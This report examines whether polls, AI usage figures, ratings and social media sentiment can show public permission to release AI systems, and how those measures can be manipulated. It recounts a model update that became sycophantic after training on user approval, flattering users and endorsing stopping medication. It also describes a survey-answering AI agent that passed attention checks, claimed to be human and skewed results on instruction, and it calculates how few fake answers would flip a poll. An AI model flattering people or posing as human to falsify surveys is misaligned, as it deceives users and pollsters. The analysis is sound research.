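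A third headline figure is that 73% support slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support several that conflict. About 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, but even more supported regulating AI like software. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported "unrestricted development", but even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. Each answer may have been sincere, but no government could adopt all the approaches that respondents supported.

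Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through an online panel, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points. It says all respondents were randomly selected but does not explain how the panel recruited its members, so it is unclear whether the poll used a probability sample.

Respondents also read that superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks, could improve itself and could outmanoeuvre human organisations. They were told that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or even weeks, and that proponents expected "enormous benefits" while critics warned of "extreme risks". Some description was necessary, since many people would not otherwise have known what they were judging, and this one included both sides. But reading that AI could outmanoeuvre human organisations just before answering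 may have affected the 64% figure.

Respondents who agreed said that a technology that did not yet exist should be delayed or never developed. When the firm asked separately who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations ranked first, closely followed by national regulators. Even the generous figure for supporters is 16%, so the poll supports Aguirre's complaint that permission is missing. The institute goes further by using the word "mandate", which implies that respondents instructed policymakers to adopt a particular course.

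### Questions that come close to permission

To resemble a request for permission, a question must name an act and the people who would carry it out, and let the respondent refuse. A later Bryson Gillette poll, of 1,000 registered voters in September 2026, came fairly close. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. The act is clear enough, but the question covers every company and every design.

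The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. Some survey respondents agree with almost any statement put to them, so the 82% is probably somewhat high.

As background, the institute mentions Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, to a vetted group of partners working on defence. A pollster could have asked whether Anthropic should release Mythos to everyone, to those partners or to nobody. The institute instead asked about "the most powerful AI systems" as a class.

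Questions about data centers are more concrete, because most people can picture a large building full of computers and know that somebody local has to approve it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a probability survey conducted in February and March 2026, found that 49% opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. ABC News reports that about two-thirds opposed new data centers nationwide, and even more opposed them in their own communities. These answers don't directly measure views of AI systems, since a homeowner may oppose a data center because of her electricity bill and still be happy to use the chatbot that runs inside it.

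None of these questions names a product or a release date. A company citing such a poll as permission to release its next model would have to infer that permission from answers to questions about something else.

### How far wording moves the answers

In March 2023 more than a thousand technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on some large AI systems. In April YouGov tested whether the wording of a question about the pause affected support for it, by randomly giving 1,000 people one of three versions:

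- The plain version, without arguments from either side, got 57% support and 22% opposition.
- The version that cited the letter and its fear of "profound risks to society and humanity" got 61% support and 19% opposition.
- The version that added the critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research got 60% support and 20% opposition.

About 330 people answered each version, so chance could produce a gap of four points. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the wordings it tried. Other factors seem to have mattered more. A few days earlier, YouGov had asked a much larger sample the same second version and found 69% support, eight points higher. That earlier poll came soon after the open letter, had a different order of questions and covered a slightly different population, any of which might explain the drop.

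Later that month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults about the pause. Its question referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than a thousand, and mentioned that others disagreed. Of those asked, 51% supported the pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral. All four results after the first poll had at least twice as many supporters as opponents, but only some would persuade a legislator that a clear majority was in favour.

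Differences in how pollsters describe AI can have much larger effects. When Monmouth University asked about "computers that can think for themselves" in early 2023, only 9% expected more good than harm. When Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that description, 48% did, more than chose any other answer. Monmouth also offered fewer answers, and 46% of its respondents said the good and harm would be equal, compared with 19% for Rethink Priorities. The two samples also differed, so the description cannot account for the whole 39-point gap.

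Pollsters get very different numbers on extinction too. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A month later, 33% told Ipsos that the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction. Both figures may be accurate, because people can be somewhat concerned about a danger they consider unlikely. Still, readers will get a very different impression depending on which figure a headline uses.

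People mean different things by "AI". For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 adults in October 2025 whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, and 50% agreed. When an AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of, some said ChatGPT, while others said fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic. A more important difference was whether they had also considered AI's effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance. Of the 36% who had, 31% saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 62% of those who had considered only its effects on individuals.

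Second Raven says that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. The survey cannot show that, because it did not assign respondents what to think about. People who already dislike AI may be more likely to bring up its effects on society. The Ipsos poll avoids this problem because it asked the same people whether AI was good for them personally and whether it was good for society. It found a smaller gap in the same direction, with 50% saying yes to the first question and 42% to the second. Product ratings mostly capture the personal judgement, but permission to deploy a system that affects everyone depends at least as much on the judgement about society.

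Changing only the label in a poll question may have very little effect on the answers. In a 2018 American experiment reported in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results*, some people answered a question about carefully managing "AI", others about "robots" and others about both. The three groups' answers did not differ. Perhaps nearly everyone wants powerful machines to be carefully managed, whatever they are called.

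### Answers from people without opinions

A non-attitude is an answer to a survey question from someone who had no view before being asked. The political scientist Philip Converse found evidence that non-attitudes might be common in surveys that put the same questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. So many people switched sides, in both directions and for no visible reason, that Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and the rest were answering more or less at random. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions can get unstable answers even from people with stable views. If Achen is right, the answers changed because the questions were vague, but the percentages are no more reliable.

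George Bishop and his colleagues found more direct evidence. They asked people in Cincinnati whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. The share fell sharply when interviewers first asked people whether they had an opinion.

Many people had given superhuman AI little thought before a pollster described it to them. Fewer than half of respondents to a Bryson Gillette poll knew that AI can already deceive people. The firm scored respondents out of 16 on their knowledge of what AI can do, and 15% of adults got seven or fewer right. When asked how superhuman AI should be developed, about nine in ten of these low scorers still gave an answer that the firm could classify.

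People also report concern readily when a pollster names something to be concerned about. In a 2023 survey, before mentioning any cause, YouGov found that 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. When it later listed possible causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 46% about AI and 25% about an alien invasion. It makes little sense to be more concerned about one cause of extinction than about extinction itself. In the same month, Rethink Priorities found that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, which supports Rogers' complaint about intensity, at least for 2023.

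Non-attitudes cannot fully explain a split of 64% "too fast" to 8% "too slow", because people who answer at random should spread themselves more evenly across the options. Many people who have never thought about superintelligence are probably wary of untested technology or large companies in general, and they apply that wariness when someone asks. It is a real attitude, although it is not an opinion about any particular system.

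### Who answers

Roser left out polls with opt-in samples, which consist of people who volunteered to answer surveys, often for small payments. In one opt-in poll he cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel recruited at random, the figure was 3%. Some volunteers click through surveys carelessly or for fun, and software can now answer for them.

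The YouGov, Rethink Priorities and AI Policy Institute polls in this section all used opt-in samples. Pollsters adjust these samples so that groups such as women, graduates and young people match their share of the population. This adjustment cannot ensure that the young people who join survey panels think like those who do not.

Two surveys from June 2026 may show this problem. The AI Policy Institute found that 56% of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI, close to Pew's 52% of adults. But the results by age were much further apart. In the institute's survey, 41% of people aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. In Pew's probability sample, it was 55% of adults under 30 and 59% of the oldest group. The surveys also differ in their wording, age bands and populations, so the type of sample may not fully explain the difference.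 Still, a politician who relied on the institute's figures would think young people were fairly relaxed about AI, while Pew found that most of them were more concerned than excited.

### When policies come with alternatives and costs

Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many say so about protecting workers. About half say the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could give all four goals the top rating without having to give anything up.

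The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, and other policies. The ban closely resembles the one the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, but covers more systems. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. A campaigner for the ban and a lobbyist against it could therefore both cite the survey truthfully, because support for the ban depended on the alternative offered.

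Support for banning local data centers changed in the same way. It was 57% when the alternative was data centers without AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative came with safety requirements, worker retraining and other protections. The description of the ban was identical both times.

The institute says it paired most policies with their strongest objections. However, it described the regulated data center only by its protections and did not mention higher prices or slower construction. The result shows how much the alternative affects people's answers, but not how much they would give up for safety.

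The Center for Data Innovation (2024) reports a 2024 British survey that made people choose between keeping the United Kingdom at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that let other countries such as China take the lead. 43% chose responsible development and 39% chose the frontier, a much smaller gap than in most of the American results on regulation. Donald Trump has used the same argument about China against slowing down AI, so American pollsters have good reason to include it in their questions. But people who preferred the frontier were not necessarily asking for unsafe AI, and the British may weigh the risk of falling behind differently from Americans, whose companies already lead.

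### Direction, trend and level

Most of these problems matter less when a pollster repeats a question over several years, because an error that stays the same does not hide a change in opinion. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives Pew's results since 2021, when 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023 and has hardly moved since. Pew changed its introduction to the question after 2021, but the later figures alone show a large increase.

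The total share of adults who are concerned about AI has been flat since 2023, but it rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup found a similar change among adults under 30, with the share who believe that AI does more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

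An AI company would therefore be wrong to claim that the US public is generally enthusiastic about AI. In every poll that included the question, only a small minority of Americans said AI was moving too slowly, and young people, who will live with AI longest, have become more worried about it.

Polls are much less reliable at measuring how many people support a given act, which a threshold for public buy-in would require. Suppose the law let a town ban data centers if more than half of its residents supported a ban in a poll. With the AI Policy Institute's figures, the ban would pass with 57% support if the poll's alternative was unregulated data centers, but fail with 38% if the alternative was regulated ones. The outcome would then depend on whoever chose the alternative, a person nobody had elected.

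## Use, ratings and social media as signs of approval

Adoption figures, ratings and social media posts record things people do anyway, so they avoid some of the problems that make polls a poor guide to how many people support a given act. A company can count its users, for example, without wording a question or deciding which alternatives to offer. The numbers are also very large. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months of its launch, and by April 2025 it had 500 million a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. More than a billion people now use AI of some kind.

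### Adoption as a vote

Some defenders of the AI companies argue that those billion people have already voted by using AI. Economists often trust choices over stated opinions, because choosing means giving something up. A person can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving up anything, but a student who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and uses it every evening gives up money and time. She also knows the product far better than most poll respondents know superintelligence, and she can cancel at any time. If she says that AI worries her but keeps using her chatbot, the defenders think her use is the better guide to what she wants.

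Her behaviour is good evidence that she finds the product useful, but weaker evidence that she is glad it exists, because she may be using it only to keep up with everyone else. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, argues that Silicon Valley's insistence that AI will soon be everywhere has pushed people to adopt it for fear of being left behind. Landymore, in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, points out that many workers use AI because their employers make them.

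Use can be a misleading sign of approval even when nobody is ordered to use a product. Suppose two clerks are competing for one promotion, and both would prefer an office without chatbots. If one starts using a chatbot, the other has to follow or fall behind, so both end up subscribing. The chatbot company gains two customers, even though both clerks would have voted to keep its product out of the office. A vote would have let them decide together instead of each responding to the other's choice in the market.

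Companies also influence adoption by deciding what to build. Jacobin's *Nobody Asked for AI* (2026) attributes the AI boom to investors' decisions rather than consumer demand, and notes that the big technology companies have spent $1 trillion on capital investment since the boom began. This argument goes too far if it means that nobody wants the products, because investors spend in the hope of finding customers and have clearly found some. But a firm that adds an AI assistant to a search engine people already use can report millions of new AI users who never chose to use it.

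Even when people choose a product freely and enthusiastically, they are judging how it benefits them. A commuter who drives to work every day can want lower speed limits without contradicting herself. Similarly, someone who uses today's chatbot to plan meals is not expressing a view on whether its maker should build superintelligence.

The argument from use is weakest for people who are not users. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* describes patients, students and job applicants who are subject to decisions they cannot appeal, made by AI systems they did not choose. If an employer buys software to screen 400 job applicants, the software company's adoption figures include the employer as one customer but omit the applicants, even those the software wrongly rejects. The employer's continued use of the software might count as its own tacit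 consent, but it cannot count as consent by the applicants.

### Rising use, falling approval

Americans' use of AI chatbots has grown, but few expect AI to benefit society, which suggests that adoption is not a reliable sign of approval. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and Landymore reports that 49% said they used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. About a quarter used them daily. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 40% expected a negative one and 31% thought it would personally affect them negatively.

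The growth in use is slightly uncertain because Pew changed its question. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that it asked in earlier years whether people had ever used a chatbot. That wording counts people who tried one once and gave up, so the change is more likely to understate the growth than to exaggerate it.

A clean split between contented users and worried non-users cannot explain these percentages. Even if all of the 16% who expected a positive effect on society used a chatbot, 33% of adults would still have used one without expecting such an effect. At least two-thirds of users therefore did not think AI would be good for society, though some of them may have been neutral or unsure.

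The pattern by age fits even less well with the idea that use signals approval. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and the most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society (48%). Those figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of young adults, or at least a fifth of young users, must have both used chatbots and expected AI to be bad for society. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reports that young adults were also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for them personally.

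Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) measured familiarity rather than use, with a similar result. The share of Americans who considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. But the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the last year, and only 9% thought it did more good than harm. Among adults under 30, the share who did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%.

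Approval has not fallen on every measure. Opinion in Gallup's polls improved for two years and then fell back, leaving its 39% almost the same as the 40% in 2023. McClain and Park found that Pew's share of adults who are more concerned than excited has barely moved since 2023. Use grew greatly over the same period, so an analyst with only the adoption figures would have missed both the improvement and the reversal.

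The best evidence for treating use as a sign of approval comes from outside the United States. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports a survey of 37 countries by Gallup and Microsoft, in which people who used AI more often tended to trust it more and feel more positive about it. The United States was one of only three countries where negative feelings outweighed positive ones, along with Egypt and Palestine. So in much of the world, people who use AI frequently probably approve of it.

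Gallup does not know why. Pablo Diego-Rosell, one of its senior scientists, told Gault that experience might make people comfortable with AI, or that people who already trust it might be more willing to use it. If the second explanation is right, users are a self-selected group who already trusted AI, and counting them reveals little about everyone else. The survey measured trust in AI to give accurate information, which is different from trust in a company to decide what to release.

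### How companies turn posts into a score

Social media seems to avoid this problem, because people who dislike AI also post about it. A sentiment score reduces the posts to one number in three steps.

An analyst first collects posts, usually by searching one or more platforms for words such as "ChatGPT" or "AI". Software then classifies each post as positive, negative or neutral. Older programs count approving and disapproving words, while newer ones use a language model to judge the whole post. Finally, the analyst averages the results, often counting a positive post as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1.

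Suppose a search finds 10,000 posts in a day, of which 3,500 are positive, 2,500 negative and 4,000 neutral. The score is (3,500 − 2,500) ÷ 10,000, or +0.10. If the analyst leaves out neutral posts, the score rises to +0.17. Now suppose the neutral posts are included, but a fifth of the negative posts are sarcastic ("Brilliant, it invented another court case") and the software counts them as positive. There are then 4,000 positive posts and 2,000 negative ones, and the score is +0.20, double the original.

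Better software can fix some of these mistakes, and an analyst who uses the same method every day may catch a sudden change in mood despite the rest. A more basic problem is that the score counts posts instead of people. Someone who posts 50 times a day counts 50 times as much as someone who posts once, and if the analyst also weights posts by how many people saw them, one celebrity's posts can count for more than those of a whole town. The score may also include posts from bots and paid campaigns.

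Most people do not appear in the social media posts an analyst collects. They may not use the platform, may read without posting, or may write in a language the analyst did not search. A rejected job applicant who does not know that software screened her application cannot complain online about the screening.

Even among people who do post, some complaints get more attention than others. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* notes that a problem attracts attention on social media when it affects nearly everyone and makes for funny or shocking screenshots. A serious fault that affects a small group may attract little. Social media can still alert researchers to something new. Posts on a ChatGPT forum about therapy, companionship and emotional support appear to have grown substantially after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024, and someone watching the forum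 could have noticed almost at once. But they could not have learned from the posts what share of users relied on ChatGPT in this way.

### What a million answers are worth

It is tempting to think that sheer numbers make up for these gaps. A pollster questions a thousand people, whereas a company may receive millions of ratings, and surely a few thousand odd ones get lost in the crowd. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how wrong this can be. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error of any sample average is the product of three quantities:

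error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answers, and σ is the spread (standard deviation) of opinion in the whole population. If everyone agreed, σ would be zero and one answer would be enough. The correlation between answering and opinion is ρ (rho). It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to answer, and positive if supporters are more likely to answer.

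The formula is an identity, so it holds for every sample, however people came to answer. We can derive it by scoring each person 1 if they answer and 0 if they do not. The average opinion among those who answer differs from the true average by the covariance between this score and opinion, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the score is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this standard deviation by f gives √((1 − f)/f).

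Suppose a country has 260 million adults who are evenly split over an AI system, and 2.6 million of them rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Then f is 0.01 and σ is 0.5. Let ρ be 0.01, a correlation that most researchers would treat as zero. The error is 0.01 × √99 × 0.5, or about 0.05, so the ratings show 55% support when true support is 50%.

A random sample of about 100 people would typically be off by the same amount, because its standard error is 0.5 ÷ √100, also 0.05. The 2.6 million ratings are therefore about as accurate for estimating national opinion as answers from 100 randomly chosen people.

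A correlation of 0.01 here means that 1.1% of supporters and 0.9% of opponents give a rating. That produces 1.43 million ratings from supporters and 1.17 million from opponents, so supporters give 55% of the 2.6 million ratings. If the company doubled the number of ratings with the same imbalance, it would still get 55%, and the 5.2 million ratings would still be about as accurate as 100 random answers. The usual formula would give the original 2.6 million ratings a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, about one-eightieth of the actual error.

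A correlation this small is realistic. Meng used a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for people intending to vote for Donald Trump, because they were slightly less willing to say so. With a ρ of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as 400 random ones. With a ρ of 0.05, even answers from half of all eligible voters would be no more accurate than 400 random ones.

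Meng could estimate ρ because the true election result was known. It can't be estimated from the sample alone, which includes only people who answered. A company with ten million ratings has no such benchmark for approval of AI, so it can't tell from the ratings how far wrong they are. Its ρ could well be larger than 0.01, because people who dislike a chatbot tend to stop using it and rating it.

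The COVID-19 pandemic provided an unusually clear test of Meng's argument. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with official counts of first vaccine doses. The largest survey, of Facebook users, received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's survey received about 75,000 per round, and the smallest, by Axios and the polling firm Ipsos, received about 1,000.

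By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau survey by 14, while the smallest survey was off by only about four. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people would. The official vaccination counts were also imperfect, so the researchers repeated their calculations assuming the counts were off by 5% or 10%.

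Adults with at most a high school education made up 39% of the population but 21% of the Facebook sample, even after the survey's organisers adjusted it, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census Bureau did adjust for education and race, and still badly overestimated vaccination. Bradley and colleagues concluded that recruitment matters at least as much as later adjustment. Ipsos recruits its panel from a random selection of postal addresses and gives tablets and internet access to people who lack them.

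Two of three other small or medium surveys the researchers examined also missed the official figure, so size was not the cause of the error. The problem also occurred outside the United States. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 answers had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with 2,700.

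The American surveys were also wrong about the trend, as their error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that this could have happened without any change in people's willingness to answer. As more people got vaccinated by choice, vaccination may have become more closely linked to the traits that made people answer. Repeating a poll on AI can reveal a change in opinion as long as the error stays the same, but a company that watches its rating climb from month to month could be mistaking a growing error for growing approval.

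### When OpenAI trained on approval

Ratings become even less reliable when a company uses them to shape the product people are rating. OpenAI did this in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The system then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data.

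Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

OpenAI then tested the combined update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to set against the favourable results. OpenAI gave those results more weight and released the update.

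OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Users posted examples of it encouraging people to stop taking their medication or endorsing conspiracy theories. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

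This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A doctor who gives antibiotics to every patient with a cold who asks for them may get excellent reviews, and if the clinic bases pay on reviews, other doctors will learn to do the same. OpenAI made approval a target twice, first by training the model to earn it and then by treating test users' approval as a reason to release the model.

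The thumbs-up button also measured approval of individual replies rather than of the model. A user who clicks it after a compliment likes that reply, but nobody has asked her whether she wants an assistant that compliments everyone. OpenAI conceded in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The ratings may not have been the main cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, listed several contributing changes and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up signal. It still says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

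Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should reduce the reward for shallow flattery, but satisfaction is still an approval signal, and a charming model might keep users satisfied for years. The company was also exploring "broader, democratic feedback", but only on ChatGPT's default behaviour, not on whether to release a model.

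### Permission that people can take back

The GPT-4o episode also provides the best argument for measuring approval continuously. In less than a year after launching the model, OpenAI released five major updates that changed its personality and helpfulness. If the public had voted on GPT-4o in May 2024, they would have approved a model that behaved differently by the following spring. They would have had no say over the flattering version, whereas complaints about it on social media reached OpenAI within days.

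Consent should be revocable, but voters can't take back a one-off vote. The Prindle Institute imagines a person whose neighbour changes her mind before a contractor arrives. The person tells an AI assistant to cancel and sees a message that the task has stopped, but the order has already reached the contractor's system. An assistant that acts on the first instruction and ignores the second treats consent as a lasting grant of power. A referendum with no provision for a second vote could create a similarly lasting grant of power over a whole country.

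Use, ratings and social media can quickly show that people have changed their minds but, as with polls, nothing obliges a company to act on them. OpenAI chose to restore the old version, but a company with fewer scruples, or one whose flaw was more popular with users, could have kept the new version. Even if a falling score did oblige a company to stop, it would mainly reflect the feelings of users, who can already leave.

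A thumbs-down rating does not record what happened, and no one is obliged to respond, however many there are. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* tries to address both weaknesses. Under its proposal, people affected by an AI system would report specific experiences that they thought had harmed them. An administrator would combine the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns would lead to action.

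The model for this is the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. One patient's heart inflammation after a vaccination may be a coincidence. If reports of it exceed the number expected from the condition's normal rate, health officials investigate and may warn the public. An equivalent for AI might reveal that a bank's algorithm was refusing loans to Black applicants with healthy finances more often than to others, a pattern that no single applicant could detect. The applicants could report the algorithm even though only the bank uses it.

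No public system of this kind for AI is in mainstream use. Such a system would still depend on volunteers, so Meng's identity would apply, and the number of reports would be a poor estimate of how many people an AI system had harmed. That matters less if the aim is to find faults rather than measure approval, because 50 detailed reports of the same dangerous error are worth investigating even if a million other people are happy.

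Who runs the system matters more. OpenAI could run one for ChatGPT, a hospital for the software that writes up its doctors' appointments, and a government or charity for the bank's algorithm. A company that runs its own system also decides which patterns require action, and could set the threshold so high that it never has to act. An independent body could choose a stricter standard, but would need legal power to make the company comply.

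People also have to know that an AI system has affected them before they can report it. The McGovern Foundation calls for people to have a right to know when a model was used to judge them, and a right to appeal. Without the right to know, a rejected loan applicant might blame her credit history and report nothing.

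## How approval measures can be manipulated

No law yet lets a company release an AI system because a poll showed public approval, so few people have had reason to manipulate polls on AI. Most of the evidence on how someone might do so comes from election polls, public consultations and experiments.

Manipulation changes measured approval without changing people's informed preference, which is what they would want once they knew the facts and arguments. Approval can also rise without manipulation. If a company publishes sound safety tests and more people then approve of its product, they have probably moved closer to their informed preference. Manipulation can cost anything from a few dollars to many millions.

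### Fabricated answers

Opt-in surveys have always attracted some people who answer carelessly to collect the payment. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, examined 11,114 opt-in responses that Pew Research Center collected in November 2024. One in ten respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of four such trap questions. According to Pew's *Q&A* on threats to polling, bogus respondents tend to answer "yes" or "approve" whatever the question, so they can inflate approval even if they have no interest in the result.

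Fraudulent responses can also fool an established pollster. In April 2025 the Bible Society published a YouGov survey that put monthly churchgoing in England and Wales at 12% of adults in 2024, up from 8% in 2018. The society withdrew its report about a year later, after YouGov found fraudulent responses in the 2024 data (Research Live, *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*). YouGov said it had failed to switch on key quality controls (The Independent, *Poll claiming increase in UK church attendance scrapped due to major flaw*, 2026).

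AI allows someone to do this deliberately, at scale and in a chosen direction. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented American. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) reports that the agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions pollsters use to catch bots and careless people. The agent never claimed to have done anything impossible, and when asked whether it was human, it always answered as a human would.

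Westwood then told the agent to favour one party. Approval of President Trump among the invented respondents rose from 34% to 98% when the instruction favoured Republicans, and fell to zero when it favoured Democrats. The respondents' stated party affiliations hardly changed, so a pollster who checked whether the sample had the right mix of Republicans and Democrats would not have noticed the manipulation.

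Westwood also calculated how many fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, and between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough. Each answer would cost about five cents to produce, and a typical survey pays $1.50, so the attacker might make a profit.

The same arithmetic applies to a poll on AI. Suppose 1,600 people are asked whether a company should release a new system, and 768 of them, or 48%, approve. Adding 65 fake approvals, at five cents each, would raise approval to 833 out of 1,665, or 50.03%, so the company could get a majority for $3.25. If a share p of n respondents approve, and p is less than half, it takes more than n(1 − 2p) fake approvals to produce a majority. The difference between 48% and 50% is within the margin of error for a sample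 of this size, but under a law that granted permission at 50%, it would still determine whether the company could release the system.

Fake answers are much less useful when opinion is lopsided. Bryson Gillette classed 16% of its 2,000 respondents as "bought in" to superhuman AI. Turning that 16% into a majority would take 1,361 fake supporters, who would make up 40% of the enlarged sample. They would still cost less than $70, but a pollster would be much more likely to notice them.

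### How common fake answers are, and what stops them

Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, which is easier than getting into one. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the better survey companies track each member's identity, device and past answers. An agent would have to build a credible account and keep it undetected, and nobody had shown one doing so. Two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, which sells survey samples, but Westwood also acknowledges that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be selected for the poll.

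Measurements from 2026 suggest that the problem varies greatly between companies. Prolific paid for a study that found signs of AI in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders could not check Prolific's detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

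A study published in October, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), answers part of this objection because it also tested 211 people in person to measure how often its methods mistook a human for an AI. Of these people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% in a sample drawn from Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted in text, so the figures don't directly count AI agents. Still, both studies found Mechanical Turk by far the worst.

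The suspect responses also affected a result about AI. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. People who let an AI answer for them may think the practice is fine, so this gap doesn't prove that AI agents favour AI. But a pollster who kept these responses would report more acceptance of AI than the other respondents expressed.

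Several common defences work against one kind of bad response but not another. Trap questions about space travel catch careless humans well. In Mercer's test, 7% of respondents said yes to at least ten of 15 unrelated questions, and removing those who fell for the traps cut this to 1%. Westwood's agent never fell for such traps. Matching respondents to voter records raised the share of these yes-sayers in Mercer's test to 12%, because many honest people had declined to give their names and addresses and so could not be matched.

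In the experiments described in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), ordinary AI agents often admitted to being AI when asked, and refused to continue. Asking fails against an agent told to lie. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that software that looks for AI-written text does little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole person, although combining several clues from the respondent's behaviour improved detection.

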